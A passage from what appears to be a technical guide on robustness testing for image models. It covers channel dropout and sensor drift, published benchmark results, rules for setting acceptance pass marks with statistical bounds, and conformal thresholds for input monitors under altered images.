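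*Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh, 2025) defines channel dropout more generally as overwriting a channel with a constant, typically the lowest or highest value in the image. Using the highest value imitates a saturated channel rather than a dead one.

"Fill with zero" is ambiguous because of the normalisation step. The network receives

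z = (x − μ) / σ

and a tester can write the zero into x or into z. Many networks use a red mean of 0.485 and a red standard deviation of 0.229, which come from ImageNet. A zero in the original picture then becomes (0 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about −2.12. A zero written after normalisation corresponds to a red value of 0.485, an average amount of red.

| Operation | Red value in the picture | Value that the network receives |
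|---|---|---|
| Write 0 before normalisation | 0 (no red) | −2.12 |
| Write the mean before normalisation | 0.485 | 0 |
| Write 0 after normalisation | 0.485 | 0 |
| Write 1 before normalisation | 1 (full red) | 2.25 |
| Remove the channel | none | none |

The difference matters because the first layer of many networks multiplies each channel by learned weights and adds up the results. A value of 0 contributes nothing to that sum, so filling with the mean has the same effect there as removing the channel. A constant −2.12 adds an offset that can be large and that later layers may never have received in training. Both changes remove the same information about the scene but can produce different scores. As with injected noise, testers should therefore state whether they made the change before or after normalisation.

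The choice of variant should depend on the fault being simulated. Setting the channel to raw zero suits a dead detector that reads as black, and setting it to the mean suits software that replaces missing data with an average. Removing the channel suits a missing dye or a sensor without the band, if the system has a record of which channels are present. A channel with the same value at every pixel is easy to detect, so a system that checks its inputs may reject the image before it reaches the model. The test should then include that check, since the model's score on such images would have little to do with what happens in use.

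Image quality filters can quietly remove this test. Mzoughi and colleagues discard altered images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels or less, a limit meant to keep the content recognisable. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the ratio is

10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared change)

If a picture's red channel has the mean and standard deviation given above, setting that channel to zero changes the red values by a mean square of 0.485² + 0.229², or about 0.288. Averaged over three channels, that is 0.096, which gives a ratio of about 10 decibels. Filling the channel with its mean instead gives about 18 decibels. Both fall below the limit, although people would still recognise most objects in the picture. A filter of this kind would pass a picture with its red channel completely dropped only if the picture had little red to begin with.

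Removing channels requires a network that accepts different numbers of them, and most networks don't. A standard vision transformer, a common type of image network, cuts the picture into small square patches and combines all the channels of a patch in one step with a fixed set of weights. Newer designs for scientific images cut each channel into patches separately. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels per channel, so eight channels produce 1,568 patches and removing four channels leaves 784. Filling those four channels with a constant instead would keep 784 empty patches in the input, where they could still influence the result.

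### Random drops and systematic tests

Testers can drop channels at random or test each possible channel loss separately. Random dropping is convenient because it gives a single score, but that score can hide the channel losses that matter.

Suppose each of three channels drops out of each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability of losing exactly *k* channels is

P(k) = (number of ways to choose k of the 3) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9³⁻ᵏ

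Suppose also that a classifier is right 90% of the time with all three channels, 60% with one lost, 20% with two lost and almost never with all three lost.

| Channels lost | Share of images | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | 90% | 65.6 points |
| 1 | 24.3% | 60% | 14.6 points |
| 2 | 2.7% | 20% | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 0% | about 0 points |

The average accuracy is about 81%, nine points below the accuracy on intact images. This understates the effect of losing a channel, because most of the test images lost nothing. If a camera really lost a channel, accuracy on its images would be 60% until somebody repaired the camera. The 60% is also an average, and could come from 85% without blue, 70% without green and 25% without red.

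Dropping channels independently is also unrealistic where channels share hardware. A broken cable may disable four bands at once, which random dropping at 10% would rarely do.

The alternative is to test every combination of surviving channels. An image with C channels has 2ᶜ − 1 combinations that keep at least one channel, so a colour photograph has 7, an eight-channel microscope image has 255 and an 18-channel satellite image has 262,143. Few testers could run all 262,143, but they can still test the loss of each channel on its own and then the loss of groups of channels that share a detector, cable or power supply.

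### Every subset of eight microscope channels

Researchers have run the full test on JUMP-CP, a collection of microscope images of cells. Each image has five fluorescence channels, which show different dyes, and three brightfield channels, which show the cells in ordinary transmitted light. The model has to identify which of 160 treatments the cells received, or recognise them as a control.

Three recent papers each present a vision transformer that accepts any number of channels. *Isolated Channel Vision Transformers* (Lian, Lindblad and colleagues, 2025) introduces IC-ViT, which first learns from single channels without labels, then from all channels together. *ChanSFormer* (Zhang, Sivanandan and Samaras, 2026) introduces a model of the same name that alternates between comparing channels at one position and comparing positions within one channel. *Disentangling Channel Semantics in Vision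 Transformers via Token Decorrelation and Composition-Aware Modulation* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuCa-ViT, which adjusts how it processes each channel according to which others are present.

The table shows their accuracy in per cent. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across combinations of channels, so it measures how much accuracy varies with the choice of channels, not measurement uncertainty.

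| Channels left | Combinations | IC-ViT | ChanSFormer | MuCa-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 95.4 |
| 7 | 8 | 79.7 ± 6.9 | 65.6 ± 10.0 | 89.5 ± 6.3 |
| 6 | 28 | 72.4 ± 10.1 | 57.3 ± 12.8 | 80.1 ± 11.3 |
| 5 | 56 | 63.4 ± 12.3 | 48.5 ± 13.7 | 69.8 ± 12.8 |
| 4 | 70 | 52.6 ± 13.1 | 39.5 ± 12.5 | 55.8 ± 13.8 |
| 3 | 56 | 40.3 ± 11.7 | 30.9 ± 9.2 | 41.2 ± 11.7 |
| 2 | 28 | 28.8 ± 7.5 | 24.2 ± 4.6 | 28.8 ± 6.8 |
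| 1 | 8 | 21.8 ± 2.5 | 20.7 ± 1.3 | 21.5 ± 2.3 |

Accuracy falls steadily as channels disappear, and the averages conceal large differences. IC-ViT loses only 3.7 points on average when one channel goes, but the standard deviation over the eight possible losses is 6.9 points. The variance of any set of numbers obeys

variance ≤ (largest − mean) × (mean − smallest)

so if no loss actually raises accuracy, at least one of the eight channels must cost IC-ViT about 15 points or more. A laboratory that might lose that channel should plan for the 15 points, whatever the average.

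Results for particular groups of channels show the same pattern. With only the three brightfield channels, MuCa-ViT gets 23.5% right, far below its average of 41.2% over all sets of three. With only the five fluorescence channels, ChanSFormer gets 61.9% right, against an average of 48.5% over all sets of five. Losing the three brightfield channels therefore lowers ChanSFormer's accuracy by about 12 points, half its average drop when three channels are lost. The same loss lowers MuCa-ViT's accuracy by 23 points, close to its average for three lost channels. Which channels are expendable thus depends on the model as well as on the biology, so testers can't assume that one model's results apply to another.

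With one channel left, all three models score between 20% and 22% on 161 classes, which is probably close to the score for always naming the most common class. In tests with unfamiliar channels, Zhang and colleagues recorded four scores between 19.53% and 19.62% for ChannelViT, an earlier model. Such similar scores would be unlikely if the model were really telling the treatments apart. If so, a single channel adds only a point or two to the score of any of the three models.

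A model's ranking with complete data is a weak predictor of its ranking with missing channels. MuCa-ViT leads IC-ViT by 12 points with all eight channels and by about 3 with four, but it has no lead with two.

Two comparisons with older models also suggest that much of the reported robustness is higher overall accuracy. ChannelViT, which has the same architecture as IC-ViT but lacks its first stage of training, falls 30.7 points, from 68.1% with eight channels to 37.4% with four. IC-ViT falls 30.9 points. Over the same range, MuCa-ViT loses 39.6 points and its predecessor ChA-MAEViT loses 39.9. In both pairs the newer model is more accurate with eight channels and with four, which helps users, but its average loss from dropping half the channels is almost the same as the older model's.

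The MuCa-ViT result is surprising because Kim and colleagues designed the model to depend less on a few dominant channels. They measured how evenly the tokens that summarise the image draw on the channels, and found that ChA-MAEViT reached 18% of the maximum possible evenness and MuCa-ViT reached 84%. Apparently, using more channels helps when they are present but does not make the model much less dependent on them.

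Testers also can't assume that similar-looking channels are interchangeable. Kim and colleagues compared the channels of each image patch by patch and found an average similarity of 0.77 for JUMP-CP, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The channels look alike because the cells have the same outline in each one, but the treatments may differ in small details that only one dye reveals.

How software handles a missing channel can matter as much as the loss itself. Kim and colleagues gave MuCa-ViT the three brightfield channels and had it estimate the five missing fluorescence channels. Adding these estimates to the input raised accuracy from 23.5% to 37.4%. The model used only the three brightfield channels to make the estimates, so the 14-point gain came from better use of the available information. A test that simply removes the channels would understate how well a system with this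 extra step performs, although 37.4% is still far below the 95.4% achieved with real dyes.

All these models trained with random sets of channels, so the tests repeat a condition from training. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the tests also cover only the loss of familiar channels. Dropping channels cannot simulate what happens when a laboratory introduces a new dye. To study that problem, Zhang and colleagues left one of three image sources out of the first stage of training and then tested the models on JUMP-CP. When the missing source was the Human Protein Atlas, ChanSFormer scored 38.4%, while ChannelViT stayed at 19.5%.

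### Losing a whole sensor

Satellite data offer a more realistic case of several channels failing together. So2Sat is a collection of small satellite images with 18 channels, 8 from Sentinel-1's radar satellites and 10 from Sentinel-2's optical satellites. The model must assign each place to one of 17 climate zones, such as dense high-rise buildings or low plants. Clouds block the optical view but let radar through, so a user can easily be left with only the radar channels.

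IC-ViT falls from 67.4% with all 18 channels to 48.6% with radar only, and ChanSFormer falls from 64.8% to 49.8%. ChanSFormer therefore scores lower on complete data but higher with radar only. Older designs differ much more with radar only. Lian and colleagues report that TemplateMixingViT falls from 55.9% on complete images to 37.3%, while ChAda-ViT falls from 57.0% to 12.4%.

TemplateMixingViT uses a shared stock of templates to build first-layer weights for whichever channels are present, then processes the combined result. ChAda-ViT keeps the channels separate for longer and pads every input to a fixed number of channels. The padding may have contributed to ChAda-ViT's collapse, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell from the scores. The scores do show that a one-point difference on complete images can become a 25-point difference after a sensor fails.

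### Channels that drift or fade

Sensors often degrade without failing completely. An ageing colour filter may let through less red, or a camera may gradually record too much of it. Testers can imitate both with a gain *g* and an offset *b*:

x′ = g × x + b

An intact channel has g = 1 and b = 0. Filling a channel with zeros is the extreme case, with both at 0. Mzoughi and colleagues also add noise to single channels, which imitates a fault that makes one colour less reliable without shifting its average.

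Measurements from real cameras can set the range for *g* and *b*. *SimWeaver* (2026) took this approach with a camera whose red channel had drifted by about 29 intensity units. On the usual 0–255 scale, that is a shift of 0.11 on a 0–1 scale, or about 0.5 after the normalisation described above. Blanking an average red pixel shifts it by 2.12, more than four times as much. A model that fails with a blank red channel may therefore still handle the drift measured in this camera. The measurement covers only one camera, so a tester using a different camera model would have to repeat it.

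As in the underexposure test for robots, multiplying stored values doesn't reproduce the graininess of a weak signal. In the earlier example, a sensor with a read noise of 5 electrons had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 at a pixel with 1,000 electrons. If a faded filter lets through a tenth of the light, the pixel collects 100 electrons with a noise of √125, or about 11, and the ratio falls to 9. Multiplying the stored value by 0.1 shrinks the signal and the noise together, so the ratio stays at 31. If the software then stretches each channel to full contrast, as microscope software often does, the altered image looks almost like the original, while a channel that was really faint looks grainy. To simulate the faded filter, the tester also has to add the missing noise.

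Training on images with dropped channels can prepare a model for complete sensor loss. A 2026 study that tested lost sensors and weak signals separately found that training with random sensor dropout raised AUC from 0.741 to 0.982 when four of eight sensors were absent. That gain may not carry over to weak signals. In such training each channel is either intact or blank, and a model can learn to ignore the blank ones. A channel at 30% strength still contains a picture, so the model may keep using it as if its values were correct. For example, white paint with 30% of its red looks cyan, and a red ring looks dark brown.

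A tester can check this by lowering each channel's gain in steps, say from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and recording the accuracy at each step. If accuracy is lower at 0.4 than at 0, discarding the weak channel would work better than using it.

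## Pass marks for a whole model

A curve of accuracy against gain or noise level tells engineers where a model weakens. To approve or reject the model, they also need a model acceptance threshold, the performance that the whole model must reach to pass. (A monitor uses another kind of threshold, which accepts or rejects one image at a time.)

Engineers normally start with the accuracy the product needs in nominal conditions. The company in the road-sign example requires 95%, perhaps because each sign appears in several frames and one misreading in twenty is acceptable. For altered images, engineers can keep the same pass mark, or lower it if the condition is rare or the car can slow down when it occurs.

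They can also calculate a mark from the nominal score itself. If a classifier is right 97% of the time, its score on 1,000 nominal photographs will vary from one set to another, with a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points. In 95 of 100 such tests it will score at least 96.1%, so if it scores less than that on 1,000 altered photographs, the alteration has probably done some harm. That harm may be too small to matter to the company. With 10,000 photographs the mark rises to 96.7%, and a classifier that drops to 96.5% fails, although the company needs only 95%.

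### Four rules

Write A₀ for the accuracy on nominal images, A₁ to A_K for the accuracy under each of K altered conditions, and Ā for the average of A₁ to A_K. Testers choose the limits F, D, R and W in these rules:

- Absolute floor: Ā ≥ F
- Maximum drop from nominal: A₀ − Ā ≤ D
- Minimum share of nominal performance retained: Ā / A₀ ≥ R
- Floor on the worst condition: min(A₁, …, A_K) ≥ W

The table applies them to three invented road-sign classifiers.

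| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal images | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| Noise | 97% | 92% | 78% |
| Colour drift | 96% | 91% | 75% |
| Fog | 65% | 69% | 72% |
| Average of the altered sets | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| Average at least 85% | pass | fail | fail |
| Drop at most 10 points | fail (12) | pass (9) | pass (9) |
| Share retained at least 90% | fail (87.8%) | pass (90.3%) | fail (89.3%) |
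| Worst condition at least 70% | fail | fail | pass |

No two rules approve the same classifiers, and no classifier passes all four.

Classifier C passes the maximum-drop rule despite having the lowest nominal score and the lowest average, because its score had less room to fall. A program that called every sign a stop sign would also pass, since its score would never drop. The share rule is slightly stricter with weak models, because 10% of a low score is a smaller drop than 10% of a high one. Saxena and colleagues define a severe failure as a loss of more than a tenth of the clean score, which is the same as failing the share rule with R set to 90%.

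The share rule can mislead on tasks where guessing earns marks. If a task has two equally common answers, a model that falls from 98% to 50% has lost everything it learned but still retains 51% of its score. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the score for guessing, g, from both numbers:

(Ā − g) / (A₀ − g)

Like the mean corruption error, the average gives every condition the same weight, but a van that drives through fog all morning gets classifier A's 65% accuracy in fog. Requiring a minimum accuracy in the worst condition accounts for this, but the result depends heavily on which conditions are listed, because adding one can lower the lowest score but never raise it.

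The two floors are the relevant rules for a product with a fixed accuracy requirement, since users experience the accuracy that remains. The drop and the share retained are more useful for measuring how much a condition harms a particular model.

### Leaders that fall behind

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how a ranking can reverse. It tests seven robot policies on 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO under 22 alterations, such as blurred images, ambiguous instructions and delayed movements, each at three severities and with five random seeds. Each policy therefore made 13,200 attempts under altered conditions, plus 200 under clean ones.

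| Policy | Clean success | Success under alteration | Drop (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% | 34.32 | 64.62% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% | 36.00 | 62.30% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 45.33 | 52.29% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00% | 57.38% | 37.62 | 60.40% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 35.67 | 62.06% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | 43.86 | 52.58% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | 39.32 | 50.23% |

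AVA-VLA and CogACT are practically tied on clean tasks, where AVA-VLA leads by only two attempts out of 200. When the images are altered, AVA-VLA trails CogACT by almost nine points.

The rules also rank the models differently on these figures. AVA-VLA does better than UniVLA on the absolute floor and the share retained, but UniVLA has the smaller drop because it started 16 points lower.

A policy can have a good average in this benchmark and still fail almost completely under one condition. The policy with the best average, π0.5, kept only 0.5% of its clean success under the strongest motion blur. TBD-VLA handled blur well but also fell to 0.5% when it lost all readings of the robot arm's own position. At least five of the seven policies would fail a pass mark of just 10% in the worst condition.

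Only 10 of the 22 alterations concern vision, so the overall score does not test vision alone. The seven alterations to instructions and arm-position readings account for about half of the gap between AVA-VLA and CogACT in share retained. A tester who cares about cameras should recalculate the average from the visual alterations alone. Chen and colleagues note that a robot with frequent communication delays needs a different weighting from one that works in poor light.

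A model that leads on unaltered images can also fall behind when testers change only the images. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on pictures of the gut taken by a swallowed camera. One is an ordinary network, and the other also receives two channels calculated from the picture, including an estimate of where there is blood. On unaltered pictures, the extended network had an AUC of 0.797 and the ordinary one 0.751. Under Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.05, the extended network fell to 0.674 and the ordinary one only to 0.738.

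The choice between these two networks would depend on the rule. The extended network has a slightly higher average over all eight alterations (0.731 against 0.724), mainly because JPEG compression hardly affected it. In the worst condition, noise with a σ of 0.10, it scored 0.492, about the same as guessing, while the ordinary network scored 0.593. These results come from one trained copy of each network, so another training run might change the small difference in the averages.

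### Requirements derived from human vision

None of the four rules specifies how severe the alterations should be, so a model can pass any of them if the testers keep the alterations mild enough, for example by adding only thin fog. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the range of severity on human performance, requiring a model to hold up over the range of visual change that does not impair people's performance.

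They measure visual change with a score from research on image quality called visual information fidelity (VIF). It is 1 for a picture as good as the original and approaches 0 as the information in it disappears. The visual change is

Δ = 1 − VIF

with Δ set to 0 for changes that people cannot see or that improve the picture. This puts different alterations on one scale. It also allows for the fact that the same setting affects pictures differently, as when extra brightness helps a dark photograph and spoils a bright one.

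About 2,000 people took part in the experiment. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then decided whether it showed a car. Hu and colleagues used eight alterations: changes to the red, green and blue values (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. For each alteration, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, and five people judged each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by Δ and used a statistical test to find the Δ at which human performance became significantly worse.

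They turned the results into two kinds of requirement:

- Correctness preservation: the model's accuracy on altered images with Δ ≤ t_c must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- Prediction preservation: on altered images with Δ ≤ t_p, the model must give the same answer as on the original at least as often as it does on barely altered images.

Here t_c and t_p are the limits of human tolerance for accuracy and for consistency. Correctness preservation requires labels, but testers can check prediction preservation on unlabelled pictures from the field. The two can give different results. If an alteration makes 5% of a model's answers wrong and corrects another 5%, the model's accuracy stays the same although 10% of its answers have changed.

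People tolerated a lot of Gaussian noise. The accuracy and consistency limits were both 0.91, so people still recognised cars when the VIF score had fallen to about 0.09. The limits were lower for RGB changes (0.82 for accuracy and 0.67 for consistency) and colour jitter (0.48 for both). ImageNet-C covers a narrower range of noise than people tolerate, so a model could do well on that benchmark and still fail on noisy pictures that people can recognise.

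None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network could fail with only a small loss of accuracy. The accuracy of ResNet-50, for example, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under Gaussian noise. The requirement allows no drop at all, and the 95% rule adds a safety margin for sampling error. Given the measured spread, ResNet-50 would have had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which was impossible because its clean score was less than half a point below 100%. Allowing a small drop, such as one or two points, would make the requirement achievable while keeping the human range.

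They also report that networks rank differently on the two requirements. Under Gaussian noise, the network that came first of six for correctness came fifth for consistency. But the six consistency results lay within about 0.13 percentage points of one another, so chance could easily explain their order.

Human tolerance is a reasonable yardstick for recognising cars, because a driver would otherwise do the same job by eye, but it doesn't suit every task. Nobody can look at a microscope picture and name which of 160 treatments the cells received, so there is no human performance to measure. The same is true of 18-channel satellite images. For other tasks, human tolerance is too lenient a standard. Drivers fail to see pedestrians in dense fog, but a company may want its emergency brake to work there, and a requirement based on human vision wouldn't cover that case.

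The range also depends on the question and the pictures. A colour change that leaves a car recognisable may make it impossible to tell a red light from a green one. When Hu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the limit for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60. The viewing time was also short, and people who could look for longer would probably tolerate more.

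The human range is therefore most useful as an upper limit on severity in tasks where people supply the labels. Beyond that limit, the label becomes doubtful, as with a sign that nobody can read. The acceptable loss of accuracy within the range is a separate decision that depends on the product.

### Allowing for chance

Suppose the company sets a floor of 88% and the classifier gets 890 of 1,000 altered photographs right. Its score of 89% is above the floor, but another 1,000 photographs might have given 88% or 90%. A cautious tester compares the floor with a one-sided 95% lower bound:

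L = Â − 1.645 × √(Â(1 − Â) / N)

Here Â is the measured score and N is the number of photographs. The square root is about 0.0099, so L is 0.89 − 0.016, or about 87.4%, which is below the pass mark even though the measured score meets it.

A classifier whose true accuracy is just below the floor has about an even chance of passing if testers use the score alone, and about a 5% chance if they use the bound. But good models need more evidence to pass under the bound. With 1,000 photographs, a classifier needs 896 correct answers. A classifier that scores 89% needs about 2,650 photographs to pass, and one whose true accuracy is 89% needs about 8,800 to have a 90% chance of passing.

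The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Five noisy copies of each of 1,000 photographs are not 5,000 independent tests, because a sign that is hard to read in one copy is usually hard to read in the others. Testers can account for this by resampling whole photographs at random many times, keeping all the copies of each one together, and recalculating the score each time to see how much it varies. Frames from one video or images of one patient should also be kept together.

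Copies of the same photographs are an advantage when testers want to measure a drop. They can count how many photographs the classifier got right before the alteration and wrong after it (b), and how many changed from wrong to right (c). The drop and its standard error are

drop = (b − c) / N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Suppose the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 originals right and 890 of the altered copies right, with 70 photographs right only in the original (b) and 10 right only in the altered copy (c). The drop is 6 points, with a standard error of 0.87 points. If the altered photographs had come from 1,000 different originals, the standard error would have been 1.21 points. With a maximum allowed drop of 7.5 points, the classifier passes the paired test, where the upper 95% bound is 7.4 points, but fails the unpaired test, where it is 8.0. An unpaired test would need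 almost twice as many photographs to be as precise. Hu and colleagues made their altered pictures from the same originals but added the two variances as if the samples were independent, which probably made their test stricter than necessary.

Even with pairing, a result for particular trained networks may not hold for the method of building them. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of their system frame by frame and found a difference far too large to be due to chance in the choice of frames. That result applies only to the networks they had trained. When they tested the method itself by comparing averages over six training runs, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.005 to +0.032, which includes zero. A company that tests one frozen model needs the first kind of evidence, but it would have to repeat the test after retraining. The frames also came from only seven patients,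 so neither calculation is good evidence about new patients.

### Testing many conditions at once

Suppose a test covers 20 conditions and uses a separate 95% bound for each. If the model must pass in every condition, the risk of wrongly approving it remains at most about 5%, because a model that is too weak in fog, for example, could be approved only if it passed the fog test by luck. But the risk of rejecting a good model grows with the number of conditions. A model with a 95% chance of passing each test has only a 36% chance of passing all 20 if the results are independent. More photographs per condition would improve its chances.

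The danger is different if testers report the conditions that the model handles well. They are then making a separate claim about each condition, and the errors add up. If the model's true accuracy is exactly at the floor in all 20 conditions, the chance that it passes at least one test by luck is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk by the number of conditions. Each test then has a risk of 0.25%, and the multiplier in the formula for L rises from 1.645 to 2.81. With 890 correct answers out of 1,000, the lower bound falls from 87.4% to 86.2%.

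Yang and colleagues' study shows how much a correction can matter. They trained a version of their network with only one of the two extra channels, and it did worse than the full network in all six training runs. The p-value was 0.031, which is the probability of a result this one-sided if there were no real difference. Correcting for five comparisons raised it to 0.156, well above the usual limit of 0.05. The test they used can't produce a p-value below 0.031 from six pairs of runs, so a single clear difference among five comparisons couldn't have survived the correction, however large it was.

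The lowest score in a long list also tends to be lower than the model's true accuracy in that condition. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in all 20 conditions and the testers use 1,000 independent photographs for each, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 88.2% on average. Testers who want to know the model's accuracy in the worst condition should test it again with fresh photographs.

### Fixing the mark in advance

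Each classifier in the table of pass rules passes at least one rule, so testers who choose the rule after seeing the scores can approve any of these classifiers. Choosing the severity, the conditions or their weights afterwards has the same effect.

A company can also get the result it wants by repeating the test until the model passes. A classifier with a true accuracy of 87.5% has about a one-in-three chance of scoring at least 88% on 1,000 photographs. If the company tests the model three times, with new photographs each time, and keeps the best result, the chance rises to about 70%.

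EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance on this in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA asks companies seeking approval to define their robustness measures and acceptable levels in the planning documents. It sets no numbers itself, because the right levels generally depend on the use. When a company tests a model's stability under small disturbances, the strength of each disturbance should represent the conditions for which the company designed the system. The extreme noise that turns most grey pixels black or white would not meet that criterion for a working camera.

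EASA separates these stability tests, which cover disturbances such as sensor noise, from tests of robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. It wants both done on the trained model and repeated on the version that will run in the aircraft. It prefers real test data but accepts synthetic data as a supplement where appropriate, for example at the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. A company could therefore use altered images to support its case but should not rely on them alone.

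EASA describes the concept paper, which is not binding, as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The trade press article *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reports the start of a three-month consultation on these specifications.

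EASA also warns that correcting a model after a failed test may make the test data unusable for the next attempt, so that the company needs a new independent set. For augmented images, that set needs new photographs, not just new noise on the old ones, because the engineers have already seen which signs the model misread, and changes that fix those signs may not help with others. The company must alter the new photographs with the same operations and hold the model to the same pass mark.

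## Accept-or-reject thresholds for single inputs

A model that has passed its acceptance test will still misread some images in use. Many systems therefore include a monitor that scores each image and raises an alarm if the score is above the input acceptance threshold. The score might measure how unusual the image is compared with the training images, or how uncertain the model's prediction is. After an alarm, a van with the road-sign classifier could ignore the reading and wait for the next frame, or slow down.

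A low threshold rejects many signs that the classifier reads correctly, and a high one accepts too many that it misreads. Engineers seldom have enough examples of failure to weigh the two kinds of error directly, so they often use only nominal images and set the threshold to limit the false alarm rate. Tests with altered images then show how that threshold performs under other conditions.

### Setting the threshold on nominal images

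A common method is split conformal calibration. The word "split" refers to keeping the calibration images separate from the images that shaped the model and the monitor. For a target false alarm rate of 5%, the method works like this:

1. The engineers freeze the model and the formula that computes the score.
2. They collect nominal images that the model reads correctly and that played no part in building the model or the monitor. Suppose they have 99.
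3. They score these images and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. They calculate a rank, k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of scores, α is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
5. They use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, τ, and the monitor rejects any later image that scores above it.

The method comes with a guarantee:

P(a new nominal image that the model reads correctly scores above τ) ≤ α

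The proof is a counting argument. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined set. The monitor rejects the image only if its score ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

This argument guarantees the false alarm rate for any scoring formula, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch the model's errors. Engineers could replace the score with a random number and still get a false alarm rate of 5%, but the monitor would then catch only about 5% of the errors.

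It also depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent images from the same distribution meet this condition, but images from a new camera, or from a winter the calibration set didn't include, generally don't.

Even when the assumption holds, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. A different set of 99 images would give a slightly different threshold, and the resulting false alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this variation for a detector of adversarial attacks. The alarm rate on unattacked images had a standard deviation of 2.00 points with 100 calibration images and 0.25 points with 2,500.

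The 5% is also an average over different kinds of images. If a tenth of the nominal photographs show signs at dusk, the monitor could reject 32% of those but only 2% of the rest and still meet its target.

Small calibration sets limit which targets can be guaranteed. With a 5% target and fewer than 19 scores, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so no finite threshold comes with the guarantee.

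### The fixed threshold on altered images

To test the monitor, engineers keep the threshold set on the nominal calibration images and apply it to altered copies of other photographs. The altered images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, so the guarantee no longer holds and the engineers have to measure the alarm rate.

Suppose the scores of correctly read nominal images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With plenty of calibration data, the 5% threshold is then 1.645. Now suppose noise raises every score by 1. An image that scored above 0.645 before the alteration now sets off an alarm, and about 26% of the images did. In general, if noise raises every score by d, the alarm rate is

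1 − Φ(1.645 − d)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. The table also gives the results for a stricter threshold with a 1% target.

| Rise in every score | Alarm rate with the 5% threshold (1.645) | Alarm rate with the 1% threshold (2.326) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |

The stricter threshold always gives fewer false alarms, but the same shift raises its alarm rate above the promised rate by a larger factor. A rise of 1 multiplies the 5% rate by about five and the 1% rate by about nine.

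Scores can also fall when blur removes fine detail, because a monitor that reacts to unusual detail may give blurred images especially low scores. If every score drops by 1, the false alarm rate falls to 0.4%, but the monitor may also miss more errors, since the scores of misread images have probably dropped too. A low alarm rate on altered images is an improvement only if the model still reads them correctly.

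### What an alarm on an altered image means

An alarm on a noisy photograph may be a mistake or a useful warning, depending on whether the classifier read the photograph correctly. Testers can tell which because they have the labels. The table shows invented results for 1,000 noisy road signs, of which the classifier reads 91% correctly. In this example, misread signs score 2 points higher on average than correctly read ones, both groups' scores have the same spread, and the noise raises every score by 1 point.

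| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 674 | 8 | 682 |
| Rejected | 236 | 82 | 318 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- Acceptance rate: 682 / 1,000 = 68.2%
- False alarm rate: 236 / 910 = 25.9%
- Error among accepted inputs: 8 / 682 = 1.2%

The monitor rejects five times as many correctly read signs as it should, so it fails on false alarm rate, but it catches 82 of the 90 errors. On 1,000 nominal photographs, where the classifier is 97% accurate, the same assumptions give 932 accepted images with 11 errors among them, the same 1.2% error rate as on the noisy photographs. The noise therefore triples the classifier's errors without making the accepted readings less reliable, but the van loses almost a third of its readings.

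Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A van that sees each sign in 20 frames can lose a third of them, provided the alarms don't all fall on the same sign. A monitor that stops a production line at every alarm would be useless at this rate. A test report should therefore give all three rates, since this monitor looks broken if judged only by its false alarm rate and perfect if judged only by its error among accepted inputs.

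Researchers who build out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, long avoided the question of noisy images. Their usual test measures how well a detector separates ordinary photographs of familiar objects from photographs of objects for which the model has no class. A detector that flags anything unusual does well on this test because none of the familiar photographs look unusual.

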